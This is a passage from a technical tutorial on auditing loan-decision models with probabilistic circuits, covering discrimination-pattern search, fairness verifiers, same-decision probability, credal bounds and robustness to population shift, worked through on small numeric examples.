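| nothing | S=1 | 0.620 | 0.452 | −0.168 | 50.0% |
| X=0 | S=0 | 0.474 | 0.685 | +0.211 | 18.2% |
| X=0 | S=1 | 0.474 | 0.336 | −0.138 | 27.8% |
| X=1 | S=0 | 0.744 | 0.847 | +0.103 | 31.8% |
| X=1 | S=1 | 0.744 | 0.597 | −0.147 | 22.2% |

At a threshold of 0.2, an auditor who checks S alone finds nothing, but an auditor who checks all six finds one pattern, in which a low-income applicant gains 21 points by revealing membership of group 0.

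This pattern describes an advantage for group 0, but the same comparison shows a 14-point disadvantage for low-income applicants from group 1. The score compares each group with the average of both, so the smaller group always has the larger score. If 90% of low-income applicants were in group 1 and the approval rates stayed the same, disclosing S=1 would lower the chance of approval by only 3.5 points, while disclosing S=0 would raise it by 31. For a yes-or-no attribute, the sizes of the two changes always add up to the gap between the groups, here 0.211 + 0.138 = 0.349. A model that passes at a threshold of 0.2 can therefore still have a gap of up to 40 points between the two groups.

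The threshold can also miss a disclosure that makes the lender refuse a loan. With a lending cutoff of 50%, an applicant who reveals nothing scores 62% and gets the loan, but revealing S=1 lowers the score to 45.2% and the lender refuses. The change is 0.168, so it does not count as a pattern at a threshold of 0.2.

Choi, Farnadi and colleagues describe a naive Bayes classifier, with one sensitive attribute and two others, that passes both of the usual checks at a threshold of 0.2. Disclosing the sensitive attribute changes the probability of approval by at most 0.109 when nothing else is known, and by at most 0.167 when both other attributes are known. When only one of them is known, however, the change is 0.225, which exceeds the threshold. This can happen because disclosing an attribute in naive Bayes multiplies the odds of approval by a fixed factor, which changes the probability more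 when it is near 50%. Doubling the odds, for example, raises the probability from 50% to 67%, but from 95% only to 97%. An applicant's probability can be closer to 50% with a half-complete file than with an empty or full one, so the same disclosure can change it more.

These patterns assume that the lender handles a blank by summing it out. If the lender's software fills in the median instead, they describe a procedure the lender doesn't use. Misfit also adds error. At a total variation distance of 0.01, the 0.685 could be off by 5.5 points and the 0.474 by 2.2, so the true change is between 0.13 and 0.29. The lender's real decisions may therefore not have the pattern that the circuit has at a threshold of 0.2.

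### Patterns that survive data repair

Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022) show in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* that a model can look fair on group measures and still have hundreds of discrimination patterns. They use COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Before learning a circuit, they apply a published repair method that changes the recorded features to make the groups look more alike, with a parameter from 0 to 1 setting the degree of repair.

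| Degree of repair | Parity gap | Patterns above 0.05 | Patterns above 0.1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.183 | 3,866 | 1,761 | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 1,320 | 311 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 11 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 64 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 894 | 74 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 578 | 34 | 0.123 |

At repair levels of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the parity gap is below 0.02 and the measure of equalised odds is zero. A verifier that checks only those measures would pass all three circuits, even though they have between 488 and 894 patterns above 0.05. A parity gap averages over everything else in the file, so the effects of a disclosure that hurts some people and helps others can cancel out.

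Repair reduced the number of patterns above 0.1 from 1,761 to between 11 and 74, but more repair did not steadily lower the count. Each row comes from a newly learned circuit, so some of the variation between rows may come from the learner. The counts are also a poor measure of how many people are affected, because patterns overlap and many describe very few people.

### Ranking and summarising patterns

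The pattern with the largest change often covers very few people. In a naive Bayes classifier that Choi, Farnadi and colleagues trained on COMPAS, the largest change was 0.42, for a group that makes up 0.02% of the population. They therefore propose a divergence score, which measures how far the distribution would have to move, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the pattern to disappear if only the probabilities of people who match the pattern can be adjusted. The pattern with the highest divergence score, married people over 30 with nothing else known, had a change of 0.19 and covered 3.33% of the population.

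In the loan circuit, removing the pattern at a threshold of 0.2 means moving 0.32% of all applicants, all low-income members of group 0, from approved to refused. The divergence is about 0.00013 nats, so the pattern barely exceeds the threshold. This minimal change makes the model fairer by refusing more people and doesn't help group 1, which is a reason to use the score to rank patterns rather than to recommend changes.

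Selvam and colleagues add three kinds of summary:

- A minimal pattern is one whose every extension (the same description with more fields filled in) is also a pattern, while no shorter version of it is.
- A maximal pattern is an incomplete description with no extension that is a pattern. Anyone it describes can escape the effect by disclosing more.
- A Pareto optimal pattern is one that no other pattern matches or beats on both the size of the change and the share of people.

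At a threshold of 0.1, all six rows of the loan table are patterns, and two minimal patterns, S=0 alone and S=1 alone, represent them all.

A separate COMPAS circuit had 1,164 patterns at a threshold of 0.1. Only 28 were Pareto optimal, few enough for an auditor to read in full. Only one was minimal, and it covered unmarried people with a low-to-medium supervision level. It stands for 512 patterns, so nothing else in an unmarried person's file would remove the effect at that supervision level. At a threshold of 0.05, none of the 74 maximal patterns mentioned supervision level, which Selvam and colleagues took as a sign that disclosing it often prevents unfair treatment.

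### Searching all patterns

Computing the six rows of the loan table took a few forward passes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With s sensitive and n other attributes, all yes-or-no, there are (5ˢ − 3ˢ) × 3ⁿ combinations. This gives 6 for the loan circuit, where s = 1 and n = 1, and 10.7 million for 4 sensitive attributes and 9 others.

Selvam and colleagues use branch and bound, which skips a whole family of patterns when it can prove that none of them exceeds the threshold:

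1. Start with an empty description and pick an attribute.
2. For each value, add it to the known part y or, if it is sensitive, to the disclosed part x. Compute Δ and record the pattern if it exceeds δ.
3. Compute an upper bound on |Δ| for every extension of the new description. If the bound is at most δ, drop the branch. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with another attribute.
4. Also search the descriptions that leave the attribute out, provided their bound exceeds δ.

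If the search ends without finding a pattern, the circuit is δ-fair. For the current x and y, with u standing for any further values that an extension might add, the bound is the larger of

|max_u P(d | x, y, u) − min_u P(d | y, u)| and |min_u P(d | x, y, u) − max_u P(d | y, u)|.

Suppose the search has just added S=0 to x in the loan circuit, with y empty. Depending on income, the approval probability is between 0.685 and 0.847 with S=0 disclosed and between 0.474 and 0.744 without it, so the bound is 0.847 − 0.474 = 0.373. At a threshold of 0.2 the search has to continue, and it finds the pattern at X=0, while at a threshold of 0.4 it would skip the branch. The bound is well above the true maximum of 0.211 because it assumes a high income in one term and a low income in the other, which no applicant can have. The loose bound slows the search but never makes the certificate wrong.

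To compute the bound, the algorithm must find the highest and lowest conditional probabilities over exponentially many extensions. Two lemmas make this feasible.

The first lemma shows that only complete files need checking, because the highest and lowest probabilities always occur on them. For example, P(D=1 | S=0) = 0.788 is a weighted average of 0.685 and 0.847, the probabilities when income is filled in. At least one income therefore gives a probability at least as high as 0.788, and at least one gives a probability at least as low. The same holds for any other blank field.

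The second lemma replaces the probability P(d | x, u) with the ratio P(x, u | d) / P(x, u | not d). Both are highest at exactly the same values of x and u, because a larger ratio means higher odds of d. In group 0, a high income has a ratio of 3.40 and an approval probability of 84.7%, while a low income has a ratio of 1.33 and an approval probability of 68.5%.

The task is now to maximise the ratio of two circuits, one for approved people and one for refused people. If the decision variable is at the top of the circuit, the root is a sum over D=1 and D=0, and its two branches are these circuits. If the two circuits are compatible, the ratio splits into factors at product nodes, and the algorithm can maximise each factor separately.

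The circuits must be deterministic at sum nodes because the algorithm takes the largest ratio over all pairs of children, which is correct only if at most one child in the numerator and one in the denominator is non-zero. Suppose two children each contribute 0.3 to the numerator and the denominator is 0.5. The true ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, but the largest pairwise ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A bound computed from 0.6 could be too low, and the search could then drop a branch that contains a pattern and certify an unfair model as fair.

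The loan circuit meets neither condition, since its two components overlap and D is at the bottom. It has three variables, so the auditor can list every case. For a larger circuit of this kind, the auditor would have to learn a new deterministic one, and the certificate would then apply to the new circuit, not the one the lender uses. Selvam and colleagues learned deterministic circuits from the start, but these were small, with 89 to 291 nodes.

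For naive Bayes the search is much easier, because the algorithm can choose the best value of each attribute independently. On a German credit dataset, Choi, Farnadi and colleagues needed to visit only one in every several million possible patterns. They also use the search in training, where the learner fits the model, finds patterns, adds constraints that forbid them, and repeats until none remain. This removed millions of patterns after a few rounds and reduced the likelihood only slightly.

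### Sampling patterns instead

Selvam and colleagues also give a faster method with weaker guarantees. Each run starts with an empty description and computes Δ for every way of adding one value. It records any patterns it finds, then picks one of the additions at random, with larger changes more likely, and continues until the description is complete. The runs repeat until time is up. The algorithm computes each Δ exactly, which only requires the circuit to be smooth and decomposable, so every pattern it finds is real. But it can miss patterns, so it cannot certify a model as δ-fair.

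This table shows how many times fewer patterns each method examined than a full enumeration before it found the top one:

| Dataset | Sensitive / other attributes | Exact search, largest change | Exact search, highest divergence | Sampling, largest change | Sampling, highest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 / 3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 26 | 29 |
| Income | 2 / 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 17 | 143 |
| Adult | 4 / 9 | 1.3 | 24.2 | 48 | 49,480 |

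Income and Adult are two datasets of census-type records used to predict income. The divergence figures use a threshold of 0.01. When the threshold is raised to 0.1, the exact search's best result, on Adult, falls from 24.2 to 10.9.

The exact search is only modestly faster than full enumeration. On COMPAS it took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 for enumeration. Computing a bound at every step offsets part of the time saved. The sampling figures are averages over ten trials, and the trials vary a lot for the largest change. On COMPAS the standard deviation was 54 around an average of 26, so an auditor can't count on a particular speed-up.

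With equal time limits, sampling found more than the exact search. In 600 seconds on Adult, sampling found 113,763 patterns above 0.05, compared with 37,167 for the exact search. In five seconds on Income, the largest change found was 0.166 for sampling and 0.108 for the exact search. Like sampling, an exact search that runs out of time provides no certificate, so for a big circuit the auditor should sample first and start the exact search only if sampling finds nothing.

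### Other fairness verifiers

Program verification, like circuits, can give a guaranteed answer. In *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016), the auditor supplies the decision-making code and a model of the population, and a verifier proves or disproves that the code is fair for that population.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) describes a verifier, FairSquare, that bounds the group ratio rather than computing it exactly. It finds boxes of inputs that lie wholly inside an event, such as "minority applicant and hired", and adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound. Doing the same for the opposite event gives an upper bound. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until the bounds show whether the program is fair or time runs out.

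In the loan example, suppose FairSquare has shown that P(S=1, D=1) is at most 0.25, P(S=1) is at least 0.45, P(S=0, D=1) is at least 0.37 and P(S=0) is at most 0.52. The ratio is then at most (0.25 / 0.45) / (0.37 / 0.52) = 0.78. This proves that the four-fifths rule is violated, even though none of the four probabilities is known exactly.

VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), runs the program on random samples until it has enough to decide whether the program is fair. Its verdict has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance, whereas FairSquare is always correct when it gives a verdict. Since VeriFair only has to run the program, it can handle code far too complicated for FairSquare to analyse.

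Justicia, which Ghosh, Basu and Meel published in 2021, turns the classifier into a logical formula and computes the probability that a random person satisfies it. SPPL, a probabilistic programming language from the same year, compiles programs that meet its restrictions into a close relative of a probabilistic circuit, then uses that to compute exact probabilities.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What it checks | Guarantee |
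|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit queries | smooth, decomposable circuit that contains the decision | group rates, gaps and ratios | exact for the circuit |
| Pattern search | deterministic circuit with the decision at the top | all discrimination patterns | finds every pattern or certifies that there are none |
| FairSquare | decision program and population program | group ratio | never wrong, but may time out |
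| VeriFair | programs that it can run and sample from | group measures | wrong with at most a chosen small probability |
| Justicia | classifier as a logical formula, with feature probabilities | group measures | formal, for the feature probabilities supplied |
| SPPL | program within the language's restrictions | probability of an event | exact for the program |

Selvam and colleagues object that the rival verifiers check only weaker properties, such as statistical parity, and often assume that attributes are conditionally independent. Both objections are fair, but pattern search works only when the decision is part of a suitable circuit, and a lender's existing code is not such a circuit. A program verifier is the more direct choice for an auditor who has the code and wants to know one ratio.

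### Biased decisions in the records

If loan officers used to turn down good applicants from group 1, the recorded decision D sometimes differs from the one a fair officer would have made, and a circuit fitted to the files reproduces this bias. In 2020, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck proposed a circuit that includes the fair decision as a hidden variable, F. Its structure makes F independent of the group and lets D depend only on F and the group.

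These assumptions do most of the work, as the loan figures show. Suppose officers never erred for group 0 and never approved a bad applicant, but refused some good applicants from group 1:

| Assumption | Group 1 applicants who deserved a loan | Group 1 refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officers refused 10% of good applicants from group 1 | 50.2% | 9% |
| Both groups deserved loans equally often | 78.8% | 61% |

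Under the second assumption, officers must have refused 43% of the good applicants from group 1. Both accounts produce exactly the recorded approval rates of 45.2% and 78.8%, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by querying only S and D. The rest of the file is useful only if the auditor also makes an assumption about how the bias relates to it.

Adriaensen and colleagues ask the developer to write the bias down explicitly in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with probabilities. A rule might be that an officer rejects 21% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The program compiles into a circuit on top of a neural network. If the network gives an applicant a probability h of deserving the loan, the circuit computes the probability that the files show an approval:

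P(recorded approval) = h × (1 − p_neg) + (1 − h) × p_pos,

where p_neg and p_pos are the chances of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval. Training compares this figure with the recorded decision and adjusts the network. For someone from a poor neighbourhood with h = 0.8, the circuit expects a recorded approval only 63% of the time, so a recorded refusal is less surprising and pulls h down less. After training, the developer removes the bias rules and uses h directly.

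The templates cover biased labels, biased measurements and historical bias. Adriaensen and colleagues report better fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels, using synthetic data with known biases and real data with estimated biases. The bias rates have to come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both the biased and the correct labels. If the program learns the rates together with the network, the best solution is no longer unique. The loan example has the same problem, and more data of the same kind would not solve it.

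### Individual fairness

Another approach changes only the sensitive attributes in one person's file. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, measure the largest change in the predicted probability that any other combination of these attributes would produce. In the loan circuit this is 0.349 for a low-income applicant and 0.250 for a high-income one. These values are larger than the pattern scores because they compare the two groups directly, without averaging.

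For one sensitive attribute, the auditor can get the answer by running the backward pass twice on the complete file, once with D=1 and once with D=0. When several sensitive attributes can change together, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Antonucci and colleagues work with Bayesian networks and turn the problem into finding the most probable state of a second model. In their tests, each dataset had at most three sensitive attributes, and trying every combination was about as quick as their method.

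A study of fourteen datasets found that predictions were less accurate for people whose predictions depended more on private features. It suggests keeping the standard model for people whose predictions barely change and using a fairness-constrained model only for the rest. Some of this link may be arithmetic, because an applicant with a predicted probability near 50% is hard to classify, and the same change in odds moves that probability further than it would move one at 95%.

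On eight of the fourteen datasets, the learned network did not use the private features in any test split, so every individual score was zero. The predictions can still be unfair between groups, since income or postcode can differ by group. The zeros may also arise because the learner drops weak connections when data are scarce, and one of these datasets has only 395 records. Antonucci and colleagues stress that the measure is correlational. It changes S in a person's file without accounting for how a different S would have changed that person's life, and so the rest of the file.

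### Recourse

A refused applicant may care less about the gap between groups than about what to change to get the loan, which researchers call recourse. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) uses a circuit to produce a distribution of suggestions for each person. The method starts with a circuit for people who had favourable outcomes and multiplies the probability of each profile by e^(−G), where the penalty G grows with the number and size of the changes the applicant would have to make. Because G is a sum over features, this factor is a product of one term per feature. The algorithm can therefore adjust the input nodes and update the weights of the sum nodes, much as in conditioning, to get a circuit with the same structure that represents the new distribution exactly. This works on any smooth and decomposable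 circuit whose input nodes can be reweighted exactly.

Suppose a lender refuses a low-income applicant from group 1 because the applicant's score of 33.6% is below the 50% cutoff. The applicant can't change group, so the auditor fixes S=1. Among approved people in group 1, 41% have low incomes and 59% have high incomes. If changing income carries a penalty of 1, the high-income profile's weight is divided by e, and its share falls to 34%.

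Most samples therefore leave the applicant unchanged, which would not get them the loan. Sabu and colleagues run each sample through the actual classifier and discard those that fail or that break known causal rules (for example, a higher degree without extra years of age). In the example, this discards about two-thirds of the samples and leaves the suggestion to get a higher income. In their experiments on three tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, they found a valid suggestion for every case they tested within a fixed number of samples.

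The real classifier checks every suggestion, so a badly fitted circuit can make the suggestions unrealistic but can't make them fail. An auditor can also compare what the lender requires of each group. At a cutoff of 50%, a low-income applicant from group 1 needs a higher income to get a loan, while a low-income applicant from group 0 already qualifies.

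## Checking robustness

The fairness checks take as given the information in the applicant's file, the circuit's weights and the population the circuit describes. An auditor can vary each of these to see whether the answer changes. Some methods give an exact result for the circuit. Others give a sound bound, a limit that the true value provably cannot cross. One method has only been shown to improve results in experiments.

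### If the lender knew more

With the 50% cutoff used earlier, the lender refuses an applicant from group 1 who leaves the income field blank, because the score is 45.2%. Learning the income would lower the score to 33.6% if the income is low, or raise it to 59.7% if it is high. Low incomes make up 55.6% of group 1, so the probability that the decision would still be a refusal is 0.556. An applicant from group 0 scores above 50% at either income, so learning the income would never reverse an approval made with the field blank.

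This number is the same-decision probability. Arthur Choi, Xue and Darwiche defined it formally in 2012, and Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, write it as

SDP = Σ_h [P(d | e, h) ≥ T] · P(h | e),

where e is the evidence so far, h runs over all values of the unknown fields, and T is the cutoff. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This version is for an approval. For a refusal, the auditor replaces ≥ with <, which fits the description in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) of the chance of keeping the current decision after seeing more.

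The distance between a score and the cutoff is a poor measure of how likely a decision is to stay the same after further observations. Chen and colleagues give two examples with a cutoff of 50%. In one, the score is 77.5% and the decision stays the same with probability 0.781. In the other, the score is only 59.9%, but the decision always stays the same because the remaining observations are too weak to reverse it.

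The same-decision probability can also show which field to ask for next. An applicant who leaves both group and income blank scores 62%, and the approval would survive full disclosure with probability 0.722. The lender can ask for one field, update its decision, and work out how likely the new decision is to survive the other field:

| Field asked for first | Average same-decision probability afterwards | Uncertainty about D removed |
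|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.818 | 0.056 bits |
| Group | 0.778 | 0.089 bits |

The usual rule is to ask for the feature that removes the most uncertainty about the outcome, and here that is the group. Asking for income instead makes the decision more stable, because all high-income applicants score above 50% regardless of group. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between the two criteria in an example with two sensors.

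In a general Bayesian network, computing the same-decision probability is PP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible cases meet some condition, and in PP^PP, checking a single case may itself require solving a PP problem. The same-decision probability fits because there are exponentially many completions h, and testing each one requires computing a conditional probability, which is a sum over everything still unobserved.

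Each test takes little computation on a smooth and decomposable circuit, but the number of completions doubles with every unknown yes-or-no field. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, where each test is trivial.

Their exact algorithm for naive Bayes avoids checking every completion. In naive Bayes, each observed value adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. In one of their examples, the log-odds start at the cutoff, which is 0, and there are three unknown fields. The first adds 3.0 or −2.17, and the other two each add 1.22 or −1.22. The search goes as follows:

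- If the first field adds 3.0, the other two can lower the total only to 0.56, so all four completions pass. The algorithm adds the probability of this value of the first field and stops there.
- If the first field adds −2.17 and the second −1.22, the total is −3.39. The third field can raise it only to −2.17, so neither completion passes.
- If the first adds −2.17 and the second 1.22, the total is −0.95 and the third field decides.

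The search visits 7 of the tree's 15 nodes. For other networks, the algorithm groups unknown fields that depend on each other and treats each group as one field with many values.

On a naive Bayes network with 30 unknown fields and 1.6 billion completions, the algorithm took 15.5 seconds. Brute force, which tries every completion, did not finish within the 20-minute limit. On artificial networks with 100 variables, 25 of them unknown and of interest, the algorithm solved more than 70% within two hours, while brute force solved none. The algorithm was fastest when the cutoff was far from the current score.

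The right circuit structure can make the problem easy. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024), in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, use a property called X-determinism. It means that once the variables in a set X have values, at most one child can be non-zero at every sum node that depends on X. If a circuit also settles the unknown fields at the top, before any other variable, the same-decision probability takes one pass. The loan circuit can be rewritten in this form:

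```
root: sum
   0.182 × [S=0][X=0] × (D=1 with probability 0.685)
   0.318 × [S=0][X=1] × (D=1 with probability 0.847)
   0.278 × [S=1][X=0] × (D=1 with probability 0.336)
   0.222 × [S=1][X=1] × (D=1 with probability 0.597)
```

For a refused applicant with S=1, the auditor compares the last two probabilities with the cutoff, takes the weight of the one below the cutoff and divides it by 0.5, which gives 0.278 / 0.5 = 0.556. With many fields, a circuit in this form can be exponentially larger than the original.

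The same-decision probability of 0.556 is exact for the circuit. If the circuit is at a total variation distance of 0.01 from its target, the scores for low and high incomes in group 1 are off by at most 3.6 and 4.5 points. Neither error is large enough to move a score across the cutoff, so the same-decision probability under the target is between 0.536 and 0.576. If a score were closer to the cutoff than its margin of error, a small misfit could change the probability from 0.556 to 1.

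The result depends just as much on the cutoff. At 46%, the lender refuses the group 1 applicant with a blank income, and the refusal would stand with probability 0.556 if the income were known. At 45%, the lender approves the same applicant, and the approval would stand with probability 0.444. Above 59.7% or below 33.6%, no income would change the decision. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how this probability changes with the cutoff.

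### If the weights were slightly wrong

The loan circuit gives type A a weight of 0.4, but the files don't label the types, so this weight is an estimate. The auditor might accept anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Such a set of possible weights is a credal set, and a circuit that has one at each sum node is a credal sum-product network. Mauá and co-workers introduced these networks in 2017. Levray and Belle (2019), in *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, describe how to compute the highest probability of some evidence:

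1. Set the inputs as in an ordinary forward pass.
2. At each product node, multiply the highest values of the children.
3. At each sum node, choose the weights in its credal set that give the largest weighted sum of the children's highest values.

Computing the lowest probability works the same way, but with minima. For D=1, component A returns 0.2 and component B returns 0.9, so the overall approval rate ranges from 55%, when A has a weight of 0.5, to 69%, when A has a weight of 0.3.

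These limits are exact because all the values are non-negative, so increasing a child's value never decreases its parent's, and because each sum node's weights can vary independently of those at other sum nodes. The best choice at every node is therefore also best for the root. The computation takes one pass through the circuit, with a small optimisation at each sum node.

Conditional probabilities are harder to bound, since the weights that raise the numerator may also raise the denominator. To see whether group 1's approval rate can reach some value v, the auditor checks whether P(S=1, D=1) − v · P(S=1) can be zero or more. For v = 0.5, component A contributes 0.16 − 0.4 = −0.24 and component B contributes 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12. With a weight of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, the total is 0.012, so a rate above 50% is possible. The auditor repeats the check with other values of v to find the maximum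 rate, 52.7%.

In a larger circuit, two parents can share a node, and one may require the node's highest value while the other requires its lowest. Using a different value for each parent then gives a sound bound, but it may not be exact.

The parity gap involves four marginals that all depend on the same weight, and ignoring this makes its range much wider:

| What the auditor bounds | Group 0 approval rate | Group 1 approval rate | Parity gap |
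|---|---|---|---|
| The gap itself, with one weight throughout | 0.744 to 0.824 | 0.391 to 0.527 | 0.297 to 0.354 |
| Each group's rate separately | 0.744 to 0.824 | 0.391 to 0.527 | 0.218 to 0.433 |
| Each of the four marginals separately | 0.609 to 1 | 0.391 to 0.527 | 0.082 to 0.609 |

All three ranges are sound, but only the first is exact. The 0.218 in the second row uses a weight of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1, though both groups come from the same circuit.

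The exact range is also narrower than the one a general misfit bound gives. Changing A's weight by 0.1 moves the distribution by 0.073 in total variation. From that distance alone, the bound would allow group 1's approval rate to be off by up to 14.6 points, but the rate actually changes by at most 7.5 points.

The smallest and largest gaps happen to occur at the ends of the weight range here. But if A's weight could go up to 0.7, the largest gap would be 0.355, at a weight of about 0.53, and an auditor who checked only the ends would miss it.

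A conclusion can be robust even when an individual decision is not. At every weight for A from 0.3 to 0.5, the gap is close to 30 points or more and the impact ratio stays between 0.53 and 0.64, well below four-fifths. But if A's weight is below one third, the group 1 applicant with a blank income scores above 50%, and the lender approves the application instead of refusing it.

One way to set the range of weights is contamination, which Mauá and co-workers used to test classifiers. It allows every mixture that gives share 1 − ε to the learned weights and share ε to arbitrary weights. With ε = 0.1, A's weight can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.46. Levray and Belle instead learn credal sets from incomplete data. Their algorithm can place an incomplete record in several clusters at once, so a cluster's share of the records is no longer a single number. Neither approach accounts for errors in the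 circuit's structure, and the calculation above also keeps every input node fixed, including type A's approval rate of 20%.

### Credal Bayesian networks

Uncertain parameters are harder to handle when the circuit is compiled from a Bayesian network, because the circuit can contain many copies of the same parameter. All the copies must have the same value, so the sum nodes can't vary independently. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) drops this requirement and lets each copy take its own value within the allowed range. The circuit then becomes a credal sum-product network, which can be solved in one pass. Dropping a constraint can only raise the maximum, so the result is a sound upper bound on the true maximum.

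In their example, a disease has three strains, and only the third is severe. The rule is to treat patients who have both a positive test and a certain symptom, or neither. The severe strain causes at most 10% of infections. Among patients who have it, half test positive, and the symptom appears with a probability v between 0.4 and 0.8. The auditor wants to find the highest possible probability that a patient has the severe strain and gets no treatment.

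The circuit splits on the test result before the symptom, so it contains v twice. After a positive test, the rule fails when the symptom is absent, which is most likely at v = 0.4. After a negative test, it fails when the symptom is present, which is most likely at v = 0.8. With different values for the two copies, the bound is

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

If v has the same value everywhere it appears, the failure probability is 0.1 × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.05 for any v. The bound is therefore 40% too high here. A circuit that splits on the symptom first contains v only once, and its bound is exactly 0.05.

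Wijk and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a different network, in which each variable can also depend on every variable before it in the chosen order. If the symptom could depend on the test result even among patients with the same strain, 0.07 would be the right answer. Because the bound depends on the order, they try 30 orders and keep the lowest bound.

They tested the method on 960 queries over small and medium-sized networks, and on hepar2, a network with 70 variables, to which they added a decision rule:

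| Test | Best available comparison | One order | Best of 30 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 queries with a known exact answer | exact answer | 0.0018 too high on average | 0.0015 too high on average |
| 192 harder queries | best of 30 orders | 0.0220 higher on average | – |
| hepar2 | their own lower bound | 0.0917 higher | – |

On the first set, compilation took 6 milliseconds and computing the bound took about 2, compared with 626 for the exact method. These averages don't limit the error on any one query, as the disease example shows. For the harder queries, the exact method ran out of memory, so nobody knows how tight the bounds are. On hepar2, the true maximum could be anywhere in a range 9 points wide, but it is guaranteed not to exceed the upper end.

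### If the population shifted

The strain example allows for a limited kind of population shift, in which the mix of strains varies. Often the auditor doesn't know which parameters will change and wants to consider every population within some distance of the current one.

A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between records to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two records is the number of fields in which they differ, a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 means that turning one distribution into the other requires changing at least 0.2 fields per record on average. Computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard in general, even when the variables are independent in one of the two distributions.

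Ciotinga and Choi introduced the Circuit-Wasserstein distance in 2025, and a computer can calculate it exactly for two compatible circuits. Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PETER*, describe the recursion, which goes through pairs of corresponding nodes:

- For two input nodes, it is the ordinary Wasserstein distance between their distributions.
- For two product nodes, it is the sum of the distances between matching children.
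- For two sum nodes, it is the cheapest way to move the first node's weights onto the second node's, where moving weight from one child to another costs the distance between those children. This is a small linear programme.

Suppose next year's loan population has equal numbers of type A and type B, so A's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The distance between components A and B is 0.5 for the group, 0.4 for income and 0.7 for the decision, or 1.6 in total. At the sum node, a weight of 0.1 moves from B to A, so the Circuit-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16.

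Here 0.16 is also the true Wasserstein distance, but in general the Circuit-Wasserstein distance is an upper bound. The recursion finds the lowest cost over plans that follow the structure of the circuits, while the true distance is the lowest cost over all plans. For example, 0.5[X=1] + 0.5[X=0] and a sum node with two fair coins as its children both represent a fair coin, so the true distance between them is 0. The recursion returns 0.5 because it has to match a child that is always 1, and another that is always 0, with fair coins.

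The bound helps an auditor compare two fitted circuits. When the variables are yes-or-no, two different records differ in at least one field, so the total variation distance is at most the Wasserstein distance. A Circuit-Wasserstein distance of 0.16 therefore guarantees that no event's probability differs between the circuits by more than 16 percentage points. For a single event, the auditor gets a more precise answer by running the query on both circuits.

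**Making a circuit more robust.** PETER uses the distance to adjust a trained circuit so that it still fits reasonably well if the population changes. It needs the circuit but none of the training data. The goal is

max over P, min over Q, of E_Q[log P(x)], with Q at a Circuit-Wasserstein distance of at most ε from the original circuit.

P is the new circuit, and Q is the nearby population that P fits worst. All the circuits have the same structure and differ only in their parameters. The method starts with P and Q as copies of the original and repeats two steps:

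1. Draw samples from Q and adjust P to give them a higher likelihood.
2. Adjust Q several times to lower the likelihood under P, with a penalty if Q moves further than ε from the original.

The hard part is computing E_Q[log P(x)], the average of log P under Q. We can compute it exactly if the circuits are compatible and deterministic, but without determinism it is #P-hard. The method therefore estimates the average from samples in step 1. In step 2 it replaces the average with an upper bound, log E_Q[P(x)], which we can compute exactly if the circuits are compatible.

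PETER's improvements are empirical because it relies on these approximations and its alternating updates may not reach the best solution. It does not certify how well the final circuit fits the worst population within ε.

Ciotinga and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with 16 to 1,000 yes-or-no variables. They compared it with ordinary maximum-likelihood training and with RL-TPM, a robust training method from 2022 that needs the data. The test records came in three versions: clean, with random fields flipped, and with fields flipped to do the most harm. Each level of corruption allowed 1, 3 or 5 flips per record. The table counts the datasets on which PETER had a higher average log-likelihood than RL-TPM:

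| Test records | 1 flip | 3 flips | 5 flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 19 of 21 |
| Random flips | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 19 of 21 |
| Harmful flips | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 10 of 21 |

Ordinary training did best every time on clean records. On randomly flipped records, PETER did best in 13 of 21 cases, ordinary training in 6 and RL-TPM in 2.

Ciotinga and colleagues write that PETER beat RL-TPM on most of the harmfully corrupted test sets, but in their reported results RL-TPM is ahead on 11 of 21. They attribute PETER's losses at higher corruption to the looseness of the Circuit-Wasserstein distance. Because this distance can overstate the true distance, limiting it to ε excludes some populations whose true distance is within ε, possibly including the worst one.

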